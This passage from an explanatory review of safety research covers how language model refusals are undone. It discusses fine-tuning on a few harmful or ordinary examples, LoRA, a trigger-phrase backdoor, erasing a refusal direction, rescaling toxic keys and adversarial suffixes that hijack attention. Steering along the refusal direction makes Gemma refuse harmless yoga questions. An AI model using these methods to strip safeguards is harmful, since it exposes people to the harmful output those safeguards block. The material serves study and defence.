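| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 10 harmful examples | 0.3 | 50.0 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 100 harmful examples | 0.3 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca, ordinary instructions | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly, ordinary instructions | 4.5 | 23.9 |
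| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight open chat models from five developers on 100 harmful examples each. The models answered between 0 and 25.5 per cent of harmful test questions before the fine-tuning and at least 98 per cent afterwards. The 200 test questions came from three categories (illegal activity, hate speech and malware) that the training examples did not cover. The training examples were all in English, but the altered Llama 2-Chat 13B also answered 98.5 per cent of the questions in Chinese and 92.5 per cent in French, up from 19.5 and 19.0. Its average score on six standard tests of ability fell only from 55.8 to 55.1.

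Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned Meta's largest chat model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusals fell from 744 to 5 out of 783 such requests. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. A layer that computed $Wx$ now computes $Wx+BAx$, where $A$ and $B$ have far fewer entries than $W$. Everything Meta's training had put into the weights therefore remained there, but the small correction overrode it.

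These results confirm the least controversial claim about safety fine-tuning, that a model's abilities survive it. A hundred examples on other subjects can't have taught a model to write malware, so it must already have been able to. Qi and colleagues found even clearer evidence when they raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies from 0 to 87.3 per cent by fine-tuning it on ten examples that contained no harmful text.

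Qi and colleagues also concluded that safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model", because developers use thousands or millions of examples and ten were enough to undo the result. But part of this asymmetry comes from the difference between the two tasks. Meta had to teach its model which requests to refuse, including disguised ones, while still answering questions that merely sound dangerous. Undoing this only requires teaching the model to comply with everything. Refusal can also be taught with few examples when the test consists of plain requests. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals into the 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful replies was 23.0 per cent instead of 91.8.

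### Harmless training data

The results in the lower half of the table are more surprising, because the fine-tuning was not meant to remove refusals. Alpaca and Dolly are general sets of instructions and answers, like those a company might use to adapt a chatbot to its own purposes. Training on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of questions about pictures, also made Llama 2-Chat less safe, raising its rate of harmful replies from 0 to 18.8 per cent.

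Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training as it learns something else, or that training for helpfulness may work against harmlessness. A dataset in which the assistant nearly always complies may also teach the model to comply. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. But the damage was consistently worse for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. If refusal were a single habit that faded all at once, one would expect the categories to decline together. Qi and colleagues suspect that the developers' safety data, or the pretraining text, covered some categories better than others.

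Adding safety data to the fine-tuning set helped only partly. With 1,000 safety examples mixed into Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo still gave harmful replies 22.1 per cent of the time, about four times as often as before fine-tuning. Testing a model after a customer has fine-tuned it can also miss harmful behaviour. Qi and colleagues made a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful replies to only 4.2 per cent of ordinary test requests, but to 63.3 per cent when the requests contained a hidden trigger phrase.

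Later methods protect honest users better. *Safe LoRA* (2024) reports a modified form of LoRA that kept a model's harmfulness score slightly below its original level even after training on purely harmful data. The method also reduced usefulness only slightly. On dialogue summarisation, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama 2's score from 34 to about 50 per cent, and the protected version reached 49. This is useful to a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers, but an attacker who has the weights can use the ordinary method.

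### Wrappers

The fine-tuning experiments leave open what safety training did to the abilities it hid. In November 2023 Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, approached this with small networks whose abilities they had chosen themselves. (Samyak Jain and Ekdeep Singh Lubana, two of the researchers, later built the artificial language of *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*)

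In the main experiment, a network learnt during pretraining to count how often a given letter, usually *a*, occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one. For a string with six *a*'s, this shortcut always gives seven, which is correct if the string has seven *b*'s but wrong if it has two. Networks that had hardly ever counted *b* in pretraining tended to learn the shortcut, and did well only on strings that fitted the pattern.

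Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. If $f$ is the old ability, the fine-tuned network computes $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is a small transformation such as adding one. Three kinds of test supported this:

- Deleting between 5 and 15 neurons restored the network's ability to count *a* and damaged its new ability to count *b*.
- A linear classifier trained on the network's internal activity could usually still read off the number of *a*'s.
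- Training the network to count *a* again took fewer steps than teaching it to a network that had never counted *a*.

In the third test, networks that had formed a wrapper recovered only modestly faster than the control. They needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for the control, which also needed a higher learning rate. Where *b* had been common in pretraining, recovery took 100 to 1,000 steps.

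A second experiment more closely resembled safety training. The researchers pretrained models to write short children's stories, some with a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One such model put a twist in 12 per cent of its stories, as did a control that had never seen twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to bring the twists back, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56 per cent of its stories and the control in 31 per cent. After 3,000 steps, the figures were 75 and 81 per cent. Nearly all the percentages in the results are multiples of one sixteenth, so each may be based on only 16 stories, and the difference after 30 steps could be nine stories against five. The training loss is firmer evidence of a difference, since it fell quickly in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the controls.

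Jain and colleagues concluded that a company could accidentally remove a model's safety wrapper by fine-tuning it on an unrelated task. Qi and colleagues had measured safety loss after such fine-tuning a month earlier. But none of Jain's networks had learnt to refuse anything, and forgetting would explain Qi's result equally well, so it remains a hypothesis that safety training gives chatbots a wrapper.

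### Toxicity that remains in the weights

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for hidden abilities in the medium-sized GPT-2, a real but small and old language model. They trained it to avoid toxic language using direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO learns from pairs of preferred and rejected texts without a separate reward model.

Part of each layer in GPT-2 works like a lookup table with 4,096 entries. Each entry $i$ has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, both of them lists of numbers. If $x$ is the network's current activity, the table adds

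$$\sum_i \sigma(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

to it, where $\sigma$ is a function that stays near zero unless its input is positive. An entry therefore contributes only when the activity matches its key. Lee and colleagues found entries whose values made swear words and insults more likely, and subtracting one of these values from the activity made the model's text less toxic.

DPO cut the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, but it hardly changed the toxic entries or any other weights. Lee and colleagues compared the weights before and after DPO using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction, and every set of weights scored above 0.99. Many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the model's internal activations away from the toxic keys.

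Suppose a toxic entry has the key $(1,0)$ and the activity is $(2,1)$, so the match is 2. If training shifts the activity to $(0.2,1)$, the match falls to 0.2 and the entry contributes almost nothing. Enlarging the key tenfold, to $(10,0)$, brings the match back to 2. Lee and colleagues did this to seven toxic keys in the trained model, and its toxicity returned to 0.458, about where it had started. The model predicted ordinary text no worse than before.

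This is good evidence that DPO bypassed the toxic entries in GPT-2 without erasing them. Lee and colleagues also offer this bypass as an explanation of jailbreaks, but their experiment does not show that. They reversed the training by editing weights and did not look for prompts that would do the same. A jailbreak would work this way only if some input could push the activity back towards the toxic keys. The experiment also had GPT-2 continue fragments of text, so it did not test whether a model refuses requests.

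Jain and colleagues found wrappers in a few neurons, while Lee and colleagues found changes spread across GPT-2. Lee and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF-style training discourages any large change in one place, and that Jain's networks could make one because they were trained without the penalty. Nobody tested this by adding or removing the penalty, and the two studies also differed in model and task.

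Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched for the parts of a safety-tuned model that its safeguards depend on. (This is a different Wei from the first author of *Jailbroken*.) Removing safety-critical neurons and ranks (ranks are the separate components that make up a weight matrix) weakened the safeguards without making the model less useful. That resembles a wrapper more than it does Lee's spread-out shift.

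The two accounts are compatible, because a change can be spread across many weights and still depend on a few. Lee's seven keys were part of the toxic ability rather than the training that suppressed it, and rescaling them was enough to bring the toxicity back. An attacker with the weights can therefore disable a safeguard or strengthen the behavior it suppresses, and both took only small edits. Lermen and colleagues hoped that locating the safety mechanism might eventually lead to sturdier ones.

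### A direction for refusal

Other researchers studied the internal activity that a request produces. For every token, a network keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) investigated whether refusal corresponds to one direction in that space.

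They ran 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones. At a given layer and token, the candidate direction is the difference between the two average activations, the same definition that Ball and colleagues later used to study transfer:

$$r=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t\in H}x(t)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}x(t)$$

Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $B$ the set of harmless ones, and $x(t)$ the activation that instruction $t$ produces. Arditi and colleagues calculated $r$ for every layer and for each template token between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on separate examples and changed the model's other behaviour least.

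In an invented two-dimensional example with two harmful and two harmless requests, the activations average $(5,6)$ for the harmful requests and $(2,2)$ for the harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, $r=(3,4)$, which has length 5. Dividing $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$. The component of any activation along $\hat r$ is 0.6 times its first coordinate plus 0.8 times its second.

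| Request | Activation | Component along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, first | (4, 7) | 8.0 |
| Harmful, second | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| Harmless, first | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| Harmless, second | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

Adding $r$ to the first harmless activation gives $(4,7)$, the same as the first harmful one, so a model that relied on this direction would refuse. Erasing the direction from the second harmful activation means subtracting $7.6\,\hat r$, which leaves $(1.44,-1.08)$. The result has no component along the direction, and the part at right angles to it is unchanged.

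Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Erasing the direction at every layer and token mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and did little damage to their other abilities. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9 before. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, fell consistently, by between one and three and a half points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest that this is because some of its questions, on conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

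Arditi and colleagues' results on Llama 2-Chat cast some doubt on whether a single direction mediates refusal. With the direction erased, the 7B model complied with 79.9 per cent of HarmBench's requests when it had no system message, but only 22.6 per cent with Meta's default one. The 70B model complied with 62.9 and 4.4 per cent, respectively. Something other than the erased direction evidently still kept these models from complying when the system message was present. Alibaba's Qwen models complied about equally often with or without a system message. The content of the messages didn't fully account for the difference between the two families, and Arditi and colleagues think the families may respond differently to system messages in general.

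The finding that one direction controls most refusals is also only weak evidence that refusal is superficial. A network could use an elaborate process to assess whether a request is harmful and then pass the result through one direction, and erasing that direction would switch off refusal just as effectively. The experiments do establish that the step between the assessment and the refusal is narrow, and that anyone with the weights can disable it.

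### What a suffix does to the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues then tested whether an adversarial suffix works through the same direction. They used 128 harmful instructions that Qwen's 1.8-billion-parameter chat model normally refused, and one suffix that got past its refusals. They ran each instruction by itself, with the suffix, and with a random string of the same length, and measured how closely the activation at the last token before the reply aligned with the refusal direction. The alignment was strong for the plain instructions and for those with random strings, but with the adversarial suffix it dropped to about the level of harmless instructions. In the invented example, the suffix might move the second harmful request from $(6,5)$ to $(4,0.5)$, where its component along the refusal direction is 2.8.

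They traced the drop to attention, the part of each layer that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention consists of many units called heads, each of which gives some earlier tokens more weight than others. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful instruction, but with the suffix in place they drew mainly on the suffix.

This result came from one suffix on one small model, as Arditi and colleagues acknowledge, and it conflicted with an earlier one. In 2023, Andy Zou and others, working on reading concepts from a network's activity, had reported that suffixes do not significantly alter a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be right if the network represents harmfulness and refusal separately. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues that found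 this separation. They took a direction for harmfulness from the activity at the user's instruction and a direction for refusal from the activity at the tokens after it. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal direction while the network still represented the request as harmful.

The distinction may also explain why the 2026 theory of refusal-escape directions and the 2024 experiments on small networks differ on whether the network still represents a jailbroken request as harmful, because the answer may depend on which token a researcher examines.

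### Attention at the last tokens before the reply

A much larger study of suffixes and attention, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, followed in 2025. Researchers at Tel Aviv University combined 1,200 suffixes they had fitted on Gemma 2 with 741 harmful instructions to make nearly 900,000 prompts. They then looked for the path by which a suffix affects the reply.

The researchers first took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention from the suffix to one later stretch of text at a time. Blocking attention to the template tokens just before the reply made almost every attack fail, while blocking it to the first words of the reply only occasionally made an attack fail. Even when the researchers had already written an agreeable opening for the model, blocking attention from the suffix to the template tokens defeated more than 60 per cent of the attacks for most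 suffixes. This is further evidence that suffixes do more than produce the opening.

They also tested the reverse on 300 pairs of prompts that shared an instruction, where one attack had succeeded and the other had failed. Copying the attention output at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one turned most of the failures into successes, even though the failed prompts still contained their ineffective suffixes. Extending the copy a few tokens into the reply produced slightly more successes. This fits shallow safety alignment, since nearly everything the attack needs is in place before the model starts its reply.

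To measure how far a suffix dominates the last template token, the researchers split the attention output there into contributions from each part of the prompt. If $c_T$ is the contribution from part $T$, and $c$ is the sum of all the contributions, the dominance of $T$ is

$$D_T=\frac{\langle c_T,\,c\rangle}{\lVert c\rVert^2}$$

The scores of all the parts add up to 1. For example, if the request contributes $(1,0)$, the suffix $(3,1)$ and the template $(0,1)$, the total is $(4,2)$, whose squared length is 20. The suffix then scores $14/20=0.7$, the request 0.2 and the template 0.1.

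Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored more than one and a half times as high as other text in the same position, including random strings, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and hand-written demands that the model agree. In one example from the paper, the harmful instruction's influence began to fade in the early layers, and the suffix became the dominant influence in the later ones.

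Suffixes that succeeded on a larger share of instructions tended to be more dominant, with a rank correlation of 0.55 at layer 20 across 350 suffixes. The researchers chose the best layers using a separate set of instructions, which guards against picking a layer that fit by chance. The relationship also held among prompts that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks producing different internal activations. But the correlation leaves most of the variation among suffixes unexplained. The most universal suffixes were all highly dominant, and so were some that worked on few instructions.

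If dominance causes the jailbreak, reducing it should stop the attack. The researchers found the strongest 1 per cent of attention contributions from the user's message to the template tokens and cut them to a tenth of their size. This needs no extra training and no knowledge of where a suffix begins. The table gives the results in per cent; AlpacaEval measures ordinary usefulness.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after |
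|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 60.0 | 9.3 | 65.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 16.3 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.7 | 54.3 | 52.7 |

The identical starting rates suggest that the researchers chose the 1,500 or so test prompts to give that figure, so the rates don't measure how vulnerable the models are. The drop is strong evidence that suffixes depend on this path, because the researchers intervened on the path itself. Suppressing the path is less proven as a defence. The suffixes came from attacks on the unprotected models, and an attacker who ran the search with the suppression in place might find others that spread their influence over more tokens.

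### More than one direction

Later studies found that a single refusal direction is too simple an account. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals due to safety, a missing ability, or an overly vague request. The directions differed, and the safety-related ones were closer to one another than to the rest. However, steering a model along any of them had much the same effect, moving it along a shared trade-off between refusing harmful requests and needlessly refusing harmless ones. Several components of refusal remained after directions were erased. The study attributes this pattern to a common core of internal features, plus others specific to each category that shape how the model words its refusal.

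According to *Minionese*, Wollschläger and colleagues used gradients in 2025 to search for refusal directions, instead of the differences of averages that Arditi's group had used. They found whole families of directions, any of which could control refusal. They also argued that telling separate mechanisms apart requires looking at nonlinear effects, which a difference of averages can't capture. Arditi's group had called their work an existence proof and warned that the direction they found might stand for "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

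The method used to compute the refusal direction still affects what researchers measure. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) subtracts the average activation on prompts a model answered from the average on prompts it refused. This contrast is closer to refusal itself than one between harmful and harmless instructions. The paper uses the activation at the last token of the prompt for Qwen3-8B, but four tokens earlier for Llama 3.1 8B. Two studies of "the refusal direction" may therefore be measuring different quantities, and a suffix that suppresses one need not suppress the other to the same degree.

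The experiments on suffixes are also limited by model size. They used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, whereas Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion. The experiments on attention all used GCG, and hand-written jailbreaks looked different in the dominance scores. The developers of the largest closed models could repeat the measurements on their own systems, but outside researchers can't.
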